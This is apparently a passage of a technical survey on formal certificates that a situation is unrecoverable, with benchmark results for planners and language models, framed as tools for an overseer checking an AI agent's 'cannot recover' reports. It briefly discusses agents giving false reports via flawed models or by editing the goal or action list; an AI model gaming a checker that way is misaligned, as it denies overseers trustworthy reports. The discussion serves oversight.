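| SYNC (jobs that must start and end close together) | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| PAINTER (treatments in a fixed order) | 12 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| MAJSP-1 (robots with more battery charge) | 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 22 |
| MAJSP-2 (robots with less battery charge) | 240 | 68 | 54 | 100 | 88 | 112 |
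| Total | 397 | 75 | 66 | 106 | 112 | 146 |

The TAMER column shows the better of two variants; the other solved only two tasks. Certification alone does not explain the gap between 75 and 146. TAMER and the two model checkers used a different input language, in which one action can sometimes replace several, and the programs also search differently. For example, nuXmv looks for an invariant instead of exploring the states one by one.

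The MAJSP tasks resemble a recovery with a budget, because the robots have to deliver pallets before their batteries run out. The certified method solved 68 of the 240 tasks with less charge relative to the amount needed to move, and none of the 128 with more. Extra charge allows more moves, which creates more states to explore. OPTIC ruled out 101 of the MAJSP tasks before searching, because no robot had enough charge to move. An incident may likewise be harder to certify as hopeless when the budget is large but still insufficient.

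### Choosing a format

The right format depends on which limit belongs to the claim:

| Claim | Suitable format | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery exists at all | Closed set, or proof about dead states | Working planners and checkers |
| No recovery takes at most k steps | SAT proof log | Working solvers and checkers, but the translation into a formula needs its own proof |
| No recovery costs less than B | Lower-bound certificate | Proved sound, with a general checker but no published planner |
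| No recovery meets the deadline, with one action at a time | Lower-bound certificate with minutes as costs | The same |
| No recovery meets the deadline, and actions can overlap | Timed automata with a certificate | Working software, tested on 397 tasks |

Timed automata look most suitable for a claim with both a budget and a deadline. Wang and Abdulaziz's method supports whole-number quantities, so a model could keep a running total of money spent and block any action that would exceed the budget. They did not test incidents with both a budget and a deadline.

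An agent that can prove the unlimited claim should do so, because that proof covers every budget and deadline. If it can prove only a limited claim, the overseer should check whether the limit is fixed. For example, a company with a budget of 60 might decide to add one more if the certificate shows that recovery requires at least 61.

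## Certificates when outcomes are random or opposed

So far every action has had exactly one outcome, but real recovery actions can have several. A restore can succeed, time out, or damage the snapshot it reads from. Planning researchers model this with nondeterministic actions, each of which has a list of possible outcomes. The agent learns which outcome occurred only after acting, so a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough. The agent needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state it might reach.

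### Lucky, eventual and guaranteed recovery

In *PRP Rebooted*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023) distinguish three kinds of plan. A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable. A strong plan is a policy that reaches the goal in a finite number of steps whatever the outcomes. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but from every state it can lead to, some sequence of outcomes reaches the goal.

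In the six-action database model, suppose the company still has the key, so that the current state is {snap, key} and the goal is {live, svc}. Which plans exist depends on what *restore* can do:

| Possible outcomes of *restore* | Weak plan | Strong cyclic plan | Strong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | yes | yes | yes |
| works, or changes nothing | yes | yes | no |
| works, changes nothing, or destroys the snapshot | yes | no | no |
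| changes nothing, or destroys the snapshot | no | no | no |

A strong cyclic plan is enough only if the outcomes are fair. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness to mean that an agent that keeps returning to the same state and repeating the same action will see every possible outcome again and again. A network that drops some connections is plausibly fair, but an intruder who cancels every restore is not. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary and strong cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature. An incident can involve both, and Rodriguez and colleagues' planner lets the user specify which actions are fair and under what conditions.

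An overseer therefore has to ask which kind of plan the agent claims not to have. In almost every real incident, no strong plan exists because almost any restore can fail, so an agent could prove this even while holding a good snapshot.

### A test for each claim

The agent can use a closed-set certificate to rule out even a weak plan, as long as no outcome of any action leaves the set.

A much weaker condition is enough to rule out a strong plan. The set must still contain the current state and no goal state, but each action applicable in a state of the set needs only one outcome in the set. An opponent who chooses the outcomes can then keep the agent in the set forever. If the current state has no strong plan, the set of all states without one meets these conditions. If every outcome of some action had a strong plan, the agent could take that action and follow the plan for whichever outcome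 occurred, so the state where it took the action would have a strong plan too.

When outcomes are fair, this test can pass a set that the agent is able to escape. Suppose *restore* either works or changes nothing. The set ¬live passes because a failed restore leaves the agent inside it and no other action brings the records back. But the agent can keep trying until the restore works.

The right condition for fair outcomes uses ranks. It comes from Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, who developed it for actions with known probabilities, although the test looks only at which outcomes are possible. The agent gives some states a rank, which is a whole number from 0 upwards. The current state must have a rank, and goal states must not. For each state of rank n and each action applicable there, the checker requires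 that either

- all the outcomes have the same rank, and it is at most n, or
- some outcome has a rank below n.

To see why this works, take any policy and pick a state with the lowest rank, m, among all the states it can lead to. The policy's next action there cannot have an outcome ranked below m, so all its outcomes must have the same rank, m. The same holds at every later step. The policy can therefore reach a state from which it can only reach states of rank m, none of which is a goal state, so it is not a strong cyclic plan. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that a valid ranking exists whenever the best chance of reaching the goal is below 1, which in a finite model is the same as having no strong cyclic plan.

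In the version where *restore* can destroy the snapshot, the agent gives rank 1 to states that have the snapshot and the key but no live records, and rank 0 to all other states without live records. From rank 1, *restore* can lead to rank 0, and *rotate* and *drop* always lead there. No action leads out of rank 0, so the ranking is valid. If *restore* can't destroy the snapshot, it either succeeds, which leads to a state with no rank, or changes nothing, which leaves the rank the same. The checker therefore rejects the ranking, and raising the rank doesn't help.

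Muise and colleagues' planner, PR2, already collects some of the information such a ranking needs. It beat the four leading planners of its kind in 17 of 18 benchmark families. When PR2 finds a dead end, it records which actions could lead there and under what conditions, then avoids them. But it returns only a policy, so someone would have to write code to turn these records into ranks.

A model that includes an impossible outcome may make a recoverable state look unrecoverable. For example, if *restore* only reads the snapshot, but the model includes an outcome where *restore* destroys it, the model supports a false report that the agent can't recover.

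### When nobody can stay safe forever

Some reports concern staying safe, as in the earlier case of the nightly job that wipes the database. To prove that harm is unavoidable, the agent again ranks states, but the test is stricter. Unsafe states have rank 0. Every doomed state has a rank of at least 1, and whatever action the agent takes there, some outcome must have a lower rank:

r(s) ≥ 1 + max over actions a of (min over outcomes s′ of r(s′))

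Suppose an intruder is trying to wipe a database protected by two locks. Each hour the staff take one action, then the intruder can break one lock, or wipe the database if no locks are left. The staff can't add locks. A state with k locks gets rank k + 1, because whatever the staff do, the intruder can lower the rank by one each hour. The intruder can therefore force a wipe within k + 1 hours, which is three hours with two locks.

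If the staff add a lock every hour, they replace the one the intruder breaks, so the rank never falls and the checker rejects the certificate. A test that only required some outcome to remain among the doomed states would have accepted it, even though the staff can keep the intruder out forever. For the nightly job, the rank can be the number of hours until the next run, provided that nobody can cancel the job.

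Doing nothing has to be an explicit action in these models. Otherwise a safe state with no applicable actions would pass the test automatically, even though the staff could stay in it forever. If chance rather than an intruder picks the outcomes, the same ranks prove less. Chatterjee and colleagues use them to show that the probability of reaching a given state is above zero under every strategy, so no strategy could guarantee that the staff stay safe, though they might do so by luck.

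### Counterstrategies

The same problem arises in reactive synthesis, where a program tries to construct a system, such as a circuit, that meets its specification whatever inputs arrive. If no such system exists, the specification is unrealizable. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) defines a counterstrategy as a winning strategy for the environment, which a tool finds by solving the game from the environment's side. In the ranking for the intruder, always choosing the outcome with the lowest rank is a counterstrategy.

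A counterstrategy works as a certificate if a checker can confirm that it wins. Hofmann and Rueß (2014), in *Certification for μ-calculus with winning strategies*, show how to check this for parity games, which can express goals beyond staying safe. Each position has a number, and the first player wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If a running service is numbered 2 and a stopped one 1, the staff, as first player, win if the service keeps coming back, even though the nightly job keeps stopping it.

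To check a strategy for the staff's opponent, the checker deletes the opponent's moves that the strategy does not use. It then looks for a reachable loop whose largest number is even. If there is none, the strategy wins. From each position, one of the two players has a winning strategy, so there is always a certificate for one answer or the other. The check takes low polynomial time in the size of the game graph, but the graph lists every position separately.

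For years, the field's annual competition did not require tools to supply any witness for the answer "unrealizable". *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) notes this and suggests requiring counterstrategies. It also suggests that tools provide ranking functions with their solutions, since finding one is the hardest part of verifying that something eventually happens.

Language models can now write large numbers of counterstrategies that pass a check, at least for circuit specifications. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a model received a specification and had to write either a circuit that meets it or a counterstrategy for the environment that proves no circuit can. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, then tested the answer. On its first try, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 competition tasks, against 1,297 for the best dedicated tool. Of the solved tasks, 752 were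 unrealizable. The competition's records listed only 419 tasks as unrealizable, so at least 333 of these answers were not in the records. After two rounds of feedback from the model checker, the total number of solved tasks rose to 1,467.

### Bounding the chance of recovery

If an overseer knows roughly how likely each outcome is, it can model the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which taking action a in state s leads to each state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The agent can then make the more informative claim that no policy recovers the database with a probability above some bound.

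The certificate gives each state a value x(s) between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be at least the best chance of recovery from there. Goal states must have the value 1. For every other state and every action applicable in it, the checker tests whether

Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ≤ x(s), summed over the outcomes s′

In words, no action may lead to a higher value on average.

Suppose *restore* succeeds with probability 0.01, destroys the snapshot with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. The agent claims that the chance of recovery from {snap, key} is at most 0.02. It gives the value 1 to all states with live records, 0.02 to states that have the snapshot and the key but no live records, and 0 to the rest. The important test is the one for *restore*:

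0.01 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0198 ≤ 0.02

*Rotate* and *drop* lead to states with value 0, and no action leads out of those. The certificate is valid.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the chance of recovery is 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere, so it is never above x. Now suppose the chance of recovering within n steps is at most x in every state. Then the best chance within n + 1 steps is at most the largest average of x over the outcomes of one action, which the test guarantees is at most x in the current state. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and so for the chance of ever recovering.

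The exact chance v satisfies v = 0.01 + 0.49v, which gives v = 0.01/0.51, or about 0.0196. The agent doesn't have to compute v, but a bound close to it has to be rounded up. If the agent submits 0.0196, the average is 0.019604, which is higher than the bound, so the checker rejects the certificate. If it submits 0.0197, the average is 0.019653 and the certificate passes.

When all the values are 0 or 1, the states with value 0 form a closed set without a goal state, so the closed-set certificate is the special case in which the bound is zero.

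A bound is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model, which must not understate the chance of success or overstate the chance of damage. If *restore* actually succeeds one time in ten and still destroys the snapshot half the time, the chance of recovery is 0.1/0.6, or one in six. A certificate that gives a bound of 0.02 would then support a false report, even though it is valid for the model.

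### Farkas and fixed point certificates

This test has two closely related versions in the literature. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, derive theirs from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when systems of linear inequalities have solutions. They merge all lost states into one state called *fail* and write the condition as

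z(s) − Σ P(s, a, t) · z(t) ≥ P(s, a, goal), summed over all states t except *goal* and *fail*

For *restore* this gives 0.02 − 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0102, which is at least 0.01, so it is the same test rearranged.

Funke and colleagues allow negative values, so they have to assume that the agent can't avoid both *goal* and *fail* forever. Suppose the agent can wait forever once the snapshot is gone, and that state hasn't been merged into *fail*. The value −0.02 passes the test there, since waiting leaves it unchanged. The value 0 then passes for {snap, key}, because 0.01 + 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.49 × 0 = 0, and the certificate wrongly seems to prove that recovery has no chance. A standard preprocessing step removes such loops. The version by Chatterjee and colleagues works for every finite MDP without that step, because it only allows values between 0 and 1. They call their certificates fixed point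 certificates, after the theorem behind them.

In their experiments, Funke and colleagues looked for explanations in the form of a small part of a model that is enough on its own to guarantee a given probability of reaching *goal*. With *goal* and *fail* swapped, the same search could show an overseer which few states make failure at least 98% likely. Finding the smallest such part is NP-complete even for models with no choices and no loops, and exact searches on models without choices hit the 30-minute limit in almost all cases. A heuristic based on linear programming did better, using less than 200 MB of memory on those models, including a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states. On that protocol, an older tool reported an error in one mode and ran out of memory in the other.

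Chatterjee and colleagues tested the certificates by extending Storm, an established model checker for probabilistic systems, to produce upper and lower bounds that differ by at most one part in a million. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic often produced invalid certificates, probably because of the kind of rounding error shown above. Rounding in the safe direction and taking smaller steps towards the answer fixed many of them. Together, an exact method and the best approximate one certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with a 15-minute limit per instance. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the code the team was writing.

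Chatterjee and colleagues proved the checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. It usually finished within 30 seconds for models of up to about a million states, but producing a certificate usually timed out above ten million states. Both methods store a number for every state, and a task with only 24 true-or-false variables has more than 16 million states. Chatterjee and colleagues leave a version that works on formulas to future work.

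### Average costs, and opponents as well as chance

Fixed point certificates can also bound the average cost of recovery. Suppose each attempt to restore costs 10, succeeds with probability 0.25 and otherwise changes nothing. The average cost x satisfies x = 10 + 0.75x, so x = 40. To verify a claimed lower bound b, the checker tests that b ≤ 10 + 0.75b. An infinite b also passes this test, so the certificate may use an infinite value only for states with a ranking that shows recovery is not certain.

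A lower-bound certificate proves that a goal cannot be reached within a budget, but an average cost above the budget does not prove this. Suppose each attempt costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.25, so that the average cost of succeeding is 40. A company with a budget of 20 can still afford two attempts, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify claims about several requirements at once, which would suit an overseer who wants the records both recovered and kept private. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to games that involve both chance and an opponent. These certificates prove that one player can stay within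 a chosen region with at least a given probability, whatever the other does. An overseer could treat the intruder as that player and "not recovered" as the region. A certificate for 0.98 would then prove that the staff's chance of recovery is at most 0.02. The software is a proof of concept, and nobody appears to have used it this way.

### Robots that cannot get back

A robot may report that its arm, after reaching in among some shelves, can't return to its resting position without hitting something. The arm's configuration is a list of joint angles, which vary continuously, so a checker can't go through the configurations one by one. Each joint adds a dimension, or degree of freedom, to the space of configurations. The usual planners sample this space at random. They eventually find a path if one exists, but can't show in finite time that none does.

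*Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) defines an infeasibility proof as a closed surface in configuration space that separates the start from the goal and lies entirely in the obstacle region, where the robot would be in collision. Any path from start to goal must cross this surface and would therefore cause a collision. The collision-free configurations on the start's side serve as a closed set, since no safe motion leaves them.

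Their program builds the surface from the planner's samples. It trains a classifier to separate the configurations that the planner can connect to the start (or to the goal) from all others. The boundary between the two classes is the candidate surface. The program then divides this surface into small flat pieces and tests whether they all lie in the obstacle region. Moving this work to a graphics processor made the method about a hundred times faster and extended it from five degrees of freedom to six. The proofs consider only the shapes of the robot and the obstacles, not limits such as how fast an arm can accelerate.

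Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace obstacle boundaries directly instead of learning a surface, so their method also identifies which obstacles block the way. In an example with a two-jointed arm, two round obstacles close off the goal, and removing either one opens a path. This is useful to an overseer because these proofs treat obstacles as fixed, which leaves out recovery actions such as a person moving a box. The overseer can use the method to find which boxes to ask about moving.

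Their program certified cases with four degrees of freedom within seconds and cases with five in under four minutes. However, its results depend on the resolution of the grid it uses to trace the boundaries. A coarse grid is faster but can miss a narrow gap, so the program could report that the robot is trapped when a way out exists. An overseer who receives such a certificate also needs to know the grid's resolution and the narrowest gap the robot could pass through.

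## Producing a certificate with planners and language models

Someone must find a closed set or a proof before a checker can test it. A planner that correctly reports that no plan exists has often found a closed set or a proof already, because it must have ruled out every route to the goal. Eriksson and colleagues showed in 2017 how several common planning methods can output the closed set that supports their answer, and Eriksson later extended this to more methods. Language models are a newer source of candidate certificates, and the checker rejects the wrong ones.

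### Searching forwards and backwards

A blind search tries every applicable action in every state it finds. If it runs out of new states without finding a goal state, the states it reached form a closed set. In the six-action database model, a search from {snap} finds only {snap} and the empty state. The planner can add each state to a BDD when the search reaches it. A symbolic search, which processes whole sets of states at once, usually stores its visited states as a BDD anyway, so producing the certificate takes no extra work.

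A search can also run backwards from the goal, {live, svc}. *Start* leads there from any state with *live*, and *restore* supplies *live* in any state with both *snap* and *key*. Going back further adds nothing new, so recovery is possible from exactly the states that contain *live* or both *snap* and *key*. Negating this gives

¬live ∧ (¬snap ∨ ¬key)

which is the formula that covers all six unrecoverable states. A backward search that runs to the end doesn't depend on the current state. An overseer could therefore run it before any incident, and afterwards only evaluate the formula.

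Large tasks have too many states for either search, so planners also use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. Some heuristics can detect that the goal is unreachable from a state, and the planner then discards that state. To certify the whole search, the planner has to justify discarding each of these states.

### Facts that can never become true

The simplest justification comes from the delete relaxation, a version of the task in which actions have no delete effects. The planner starts with the variables that are true in the current state. It applies every action whose preconditions it has collected, adds the new variables, and repeats until nothing changes, which gives a final set R. If a goal variable is missing from R, the state is unrecoverable, and the certificate is the condition that every variable outside R is false.

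Three versions of the database example show the method at work:

| Round | Six actions, from {snap} | With *escrow*, from {snap} | With *escrow*, snapshot deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | snap | snap | nothing |
| 1 | *drop* adds nothing | *escrow* adds key | *escrow* adds key |
| 2 | – | *restore* adds live | *rotate* adds nothing |
| 3 | – | *start* adds svc | – |
| R | {snap} | all four variables | {key} |
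| Certificate | ¬live ∧ ¬key ∧ ¬svc | none | ¬live ∧ ¬snap ∧ ¬svc |

The certificate is valid because the set of states whose true variables are all in R contains the current state, contains no goal state, and is closed. It contains no goal state because at least one goal variable is false in every state in the set. It is closed because any action a that is applicable in a state t in the set has its preconditions in R, so the planner has already applied a and put its add effects in R. Delete effects only remove variables, so all the true variables of t[a] are in R too.

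The computation takes time linear in the size of the task. The certificate is a list of negated variables, so it fits all three restricted forms, BDD, Horn and 2-CNF.

However, the method misses cases where each fact can be obtained, but not all of them at once. In the example with the security lock, the company has the snapshot and the key, but it can open the lock only by giving up one of them. The relaxation ignores this loss, so after *rotate* it treats the lock as open and the old key as still available. This makes *restore* seem possible, and the planner gets no certificate even though the database is lost.

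### Combinations that can never hold together

Critical-path heuristics, written hᵐ, track combinations of up to m variables. Suppose first that only *rotate* opens the lock. The heuristic h² considers the pair *key* and *clear*. *Rotate* adds *clear* but removes *key*, and no action adds *key*, so the two are never true together. *Restore* needs both, so *live* and *svc* can never become true either. The certificate is

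¬live ∧ ¬svc ∧ (¬key ∨ ¬clear)

In the original version, *drop* opens the lock too. The company can now have any two of *snap*, *key* and *clear*, so h² finds no impossible pair among them and produces no certificate. The heuristic h³ finds that the three are never true together:

¬live ∧ ¬svc ∧ (¬snap ∨ ¬key ∨ ¬clear)

This Horn formula serves the same purpose as the three sets in the 17-line proof. But tracking larger combinations takes a lot of computation, because a task with 300 variables has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples.

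Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner tracks only selected combinations. When its search reaches a dead end that the heuristic missed, it adds combinations until the heuristic recognises it. In the lock example, one triple is enough. The planner can continue until the heuristic recognises the starting state as a dead end. The certificate is then a single Horn formula, however many states the search visited.

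### Abstractions and traps

An abstraction groups states to make the task smaller. A pattern database, the simplest kind, keeps only some of the variables. In the six-action model, suppose the planner keeps *live* and *key*. If both are false, no action changes either of them, so this abstract state is a dead end. It contains exactly the real states that satisfy ¬live ∧ ¬key, the formula in the first closed-set certificate. One BDD covers every dead end that the abstraction finds, so the planner writes it only once.

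Merge-and-shrink generalises this method. It combines small abstractions step by step and merges abstract states to keep the result manageable. Eriksson gives an efficient way to turn the result into a BDD if the planner adds one variable at a time. The planner must also not discard states that the starting state cannot reach, which many implementations do even if a plan exists from those states. Such states are dead but not unrecoverable, and including them in the closed set can invalidate it.

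The Trapper algorithm, by Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, lists small combinations of facts that are incompatible with the goal. It repeatedly removes any combination that some action can turn into something not on the list. The remaining combinations form a trap, such as the positions of a Sokoban box along a wall. Trapper uses h² to determine what is incompatible with the goal, so the certificate must also include the pairs of facts that h² finds impossible. In the form that Eriksson and colleagues describe, the certificate repeats these pairs for every combination in the trap.

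### Which method to choose

Eriksson tested several of these methods on 697 unsolvable tasks, with 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory for each. Two families of tasks, NoMystery and Rovers, made up almost half of the set. Most of their tasks come from a collection in which resources are too scarce to reach the goal. The table shows how many proofs each planner wrote:

| Method | All 697 tasks | NoMystery and Rovers (344) | Other families (353) |
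|---|---|---|---|
| Delete relaxation (h^max) | 172 | 46 | 126 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 212 | 69 | 143 |
| h² | 185 | 111 | 74 |
| Merge-and-shrink and h² together | 209 | 124 | 85 |
| Learned combinations | 388 | 293 | 95 |

Learning combinations leads overall only because of the two large families. On the other families, merge-and-shrink wrote 1.5 times as many proofs. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of incident to expect should probably run several methods side by side. The extra work of writing proofs also made some planners exceed the limits on tasks they could otherwise have ruled out.

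Some methods remain hard to certify, such as partial order reduction, which avoids trying the same actions in every order. If a plan has to turn on n light switches, a breadth-first search may visit 2ⁿ states, even though any order would work. As with the two interchangeable backups, the skipped states are not necessarily dead. Eriksson and colleagues consider partial order reduction techniques good candidates for certification because researchers have published several flawed versions.

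Merge-and-shrink is another hard case when it combines groups of variables instead of adding them one at a time, because the decision diagram may become too large. A dead-end potential assigns each state a number that no action can raise. If every goal state has a higher number than the current state, no plan exists, and the states whose numbers are no higher than the current state's form a closed set. Eriksson left open how to write this set as a formula. When the number is a weighted sum of the variables, the set is a single pseudo-Boolean constraint, so the format for lower-bound certificates might suit it.

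### Guessing with a language model

For the six-action model of the database, a language model might first propose ¬live. The checker would reject this because *restore* leads from the state {snap, key} to a state outside the set. Given that counterexample, the language model could add ¬key, and the checker would accept the result.

Nobody appears to have measured how well language models write certificates for unsolvable planning tasks. Related evidence comes from the counterstrategies that GPT-5.5 wrote for circuit specifications and from work on physical systems. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates for systems whose variables change according to given equations. A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable by assigning each state a value that never rises as the system moves. A barrier certificate proves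 that a system stays out of an unsafe region.

A barrier certificate is a function B that is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in the unsafe region. In continuous time, B must also be increasing wherever it equals 0, so the system can't cross the boundary. The states with B ≥ 0 then act as a closed set. If B were negative at the goal instead of in the unsafe region, the same argument would prove that the system never reaches it.

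For systems with controls, the model in LLM2Cert also proposes a controller, and the certificate covers only the system under that controller. A certificate of no recovery, however, has to cover every action anyone could take.

### How the repair loop works

In one task, two variables start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function

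B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

The states with B ≥ 0 form a disc of radius 1 around the origin. This disc contains every starting state and does not touch the unsafe disc. The program turned the proposal into four conditions to prove: the controller stays within its limits, B is at least 0 at the start, B is negative in the unsafe region, and B increases on the boundary.

The program first tests such conditions at thousands of sample points, which catches many bad guesses with little computation but doesn't prove that the conditions hold. It then usually gives each condition to SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to arithmetic and look for a counterexample. If they find one, the program sends it back to the model, which makes a new proposal. If they prove that none exists, the condition holds.

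In this task the solvers proved the first three conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds, so the program prompted the model for a proof in Lean. The first attempt misnamed a known result, and the second applied a result incorrectly. The model received Lean's error messages after each failure, and its third proof passed.

The model can write only the body of the proof and can't change the statement to be proved. The program also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra assumptions. An overseer would also need to keep the agent from changing the statement, since an agent that could edit the goal or the list of actions could make its own claim easier to prove.

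### Results and failures of LLM2Cert

Cao and colleagues allowed up to five proposals and 40 minutes for each system. LLM2Cert produced a verified certificate for 81 of 105 systems, and 63 of these needed no feedback. Of those 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone could verify 59 and Lean alone could verify 64, so both checking methods were needed to verify them all.

The model repaired many more proofs when the feedback was more detailed. Of 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, it repaired the proof for 1 when told only that it had failed, for 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and for 21 when the messages also classified the error, located it and suggested existing results. A checker that reports the failed action and a counterexample state would probably help a model with planning certificates in a similar way.

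Cao and colleagues also compared LLM2Cert with five older programs on the 51 systems that at least one of them supported. LLM2Cert verified 40 under exact conditions. The older programs verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. Some of the programs allowed numerical tolerances or left out a small region around the origin.

Most of LLM2Cert's 24 failed runs hit a time limit. Six produced no readable proposal before the deadline, and 13 hit a timeout or the deadline while working in Lean. Three ended with an invalid Lean response, one hit a usage limit, and in one the model gave up. In three of the 24, the program had also confirmed that a proposal violated one of its conditions.

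### Recognising a dead end without help

A model may also report that a task has no solution without offering any certificate. Earlier studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) overturned this for newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. On freshly written tasks, GPT-5 performed about as well as the standard planners, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best planners even when the researchers replaced all meaningful names. These results are about finding plans, and a model that is good at this may still be poor at noticing that no plan exists.

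*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured how often such systems recognise that a task is unsolvable. They did so in only 32 of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks (8.9%). The best combinations of model and method recognised only 4 of 10 tasks. Of the 22 detections by systems that planned in advance, 13 came from one task, in which a robot's grippers can never pick up a ball. The tested models included GPT-4o, from 2024, so the newest models may do better.

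In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, a system wrongly claimed only once that no plan existed. The whole test produced 33 reports of "no plan", so 32 of them (97%) were correct. An overseer could trust a smaller share of such reports if unrecoverable situations were rarer than in the test, where a fifth of the runs used unsolvable tasks. If only 1 incident in 100 were unrecoverable, the same error rates would make just 56% of the reports correct. That estimate is rough because it depends on a single false report.

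The more common failure was to keep trying. Among systems that acted step by step, about nine in ten missed cases ended when the system tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. In a real incident, an agent that keeps trying could do further damage, and the overseer would have no report to check. It may therefore be worth running a planner on the current state even when the agent hasn't reported being stuck.

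### Planners and language models compared

The two kinds of producer have not been tested on the same tasks, so their success rates can't be compared directly:

| | Planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Up to 388 of 697 unsolvable planning tasks with one method | 81 of 105 physical systems in LLM2Cert |
| Cost | Up to 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB per task | About 8 minutes and 15,000 tokens per verified system, on average |
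| Possible arguments | Only those that its method can find | Any that the checker can read |
| Usual failure | Runs out of time or memory and delivers nothing | Makes plausible guesses that the checker rejects, or runs out of time |

When the checker rejects a certificate guessed by a language model, the overseer learns slightly more than from a planner's timeout, because the counterexample shows where the argument fails. But neither a rejection nor a timeout is evidence that recovery is possible. The model can also follow a rejected certificate with another that looks just as convincing, so the overseer should ignore how persuasive the explanation sounds and wait for the checker's result.

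A language model could also help a planner by reading the incident report and suggesting which variables an abstraction should keep, or which combinations the planner should track. A bad suggestion would only waste time. In the database example, suggesting *live* and *key* would be enough for the planner to find the certificate.

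## What checking costs

The planner or language model uses time and memory to write a certificate, the overseer has to receive and store it, and the checker uses time and memory to verify it. These demands are negligible in the database examples, because the formula ¬live ∧ ¬key is a few bytes long and the checker runs eight short tests. On larger tasks, planners have written certificates of several gigabytes, and a checker has run for more than four hours on some certificates.

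### When polynomial time is too slow

The closed-set and proof formats guarantee that checking takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate, but that can still be a long time. Suppose a planner explored a million states, with ten applicable actions in each, and delivers a split certificate with one set per state. The checker must find where each of the 10 million steps leads. If it compares every step with every set, it makes up to 10¹³ comparisons, which could take almost four months at a million per second. If the planner names the set each step leads to, the checker makes 10 million comparisons, which takes ten seconds.

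Eriksson measured the effect of such hints in the 2019 thesis. The planner wrote them to a separate file, which usually added little to the total size. Without that file, the checker confirmed 66 certificates within four hours instead of 146 for the h^max planner, and 114 instead of 187 for merge-and-shrink. An overseer can safely ask an untrusted agent for hints because the checker still tests the set that each hint names, so a wrong hint can't make it accept a false claim.

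If the certificate is exponentially longer than the description of the task, hints don't help enough, because even reading it once takes exponential time.

### Why some certificates have to be long

A better format can't solve this problem for every task, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The argument has five steps:

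1. Deciding whether a planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a program can translate any other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time.
2. Deciding that a task has no plan is PSPACE-complete too, because a program that answers one question also answers the other if it swaps "yes" and "no".
3. Suppose every unsolvable task had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. Unsolvability would then be in NP.
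4. Every other PSPACE problem would also be in NP. To certify a "yes", one would translate the problem into a planning task that is unsolvable exactly when the answer is "yes", and then supply the certificate for that task.
5. Every NP problem is in PSPACE, because a program can try all possible certificates one after another and reuse the same memory. NP and PSPACE would therefore be equal.

If the classes differ, some unsolvable tasks have no short certificate in any possible format with a fast checker. Abdulaziz and Kurz call this a fundamental problem with certified computation for planning.

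Plans can also be too long. For example, a task can model an n-digit binary counter that starts at zero and must reach all ones by adding one at a time. The only direct route takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a billion for 30 digits. However, Wang and Abdulaziz note that plans are usually short in practice. The argument about certificates also concerns only the worst case, so it takes experiments to find out how often length is a problem.

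### The 2017 experiment

Eriksson and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2017, on 702 unsolvable tasks. They extended the planner Fast Downward to write closed-set certificates as BDDs and tested it with two methods of recognising dead ends, h^max and merge-and-shrink. For each task, the planner had 30 minutes and the checker had 4 hours, each with 2 GiB of memory.

| | h^max | Merge-and-shrink |
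|---|---|---|
| Solved by the ordinary planner | 212 | 223 |
| Solved with a certificate | 136 (64% of those solved) | 191 (86%) |
| Certificate checked | 123 (90% of those written) | 155 (81%) |
| End-to-end rate | 58% | 70% |

The end-to-end rate is the share of correct "unsolvable" answers that the checker could confirm. Even with the better method, three in ten correct answers had no confirmed certificate. With h^max, most failures occurred while the planner was writing the certificate, whereas with merge-and-shrink, slightly more occurred during checking.

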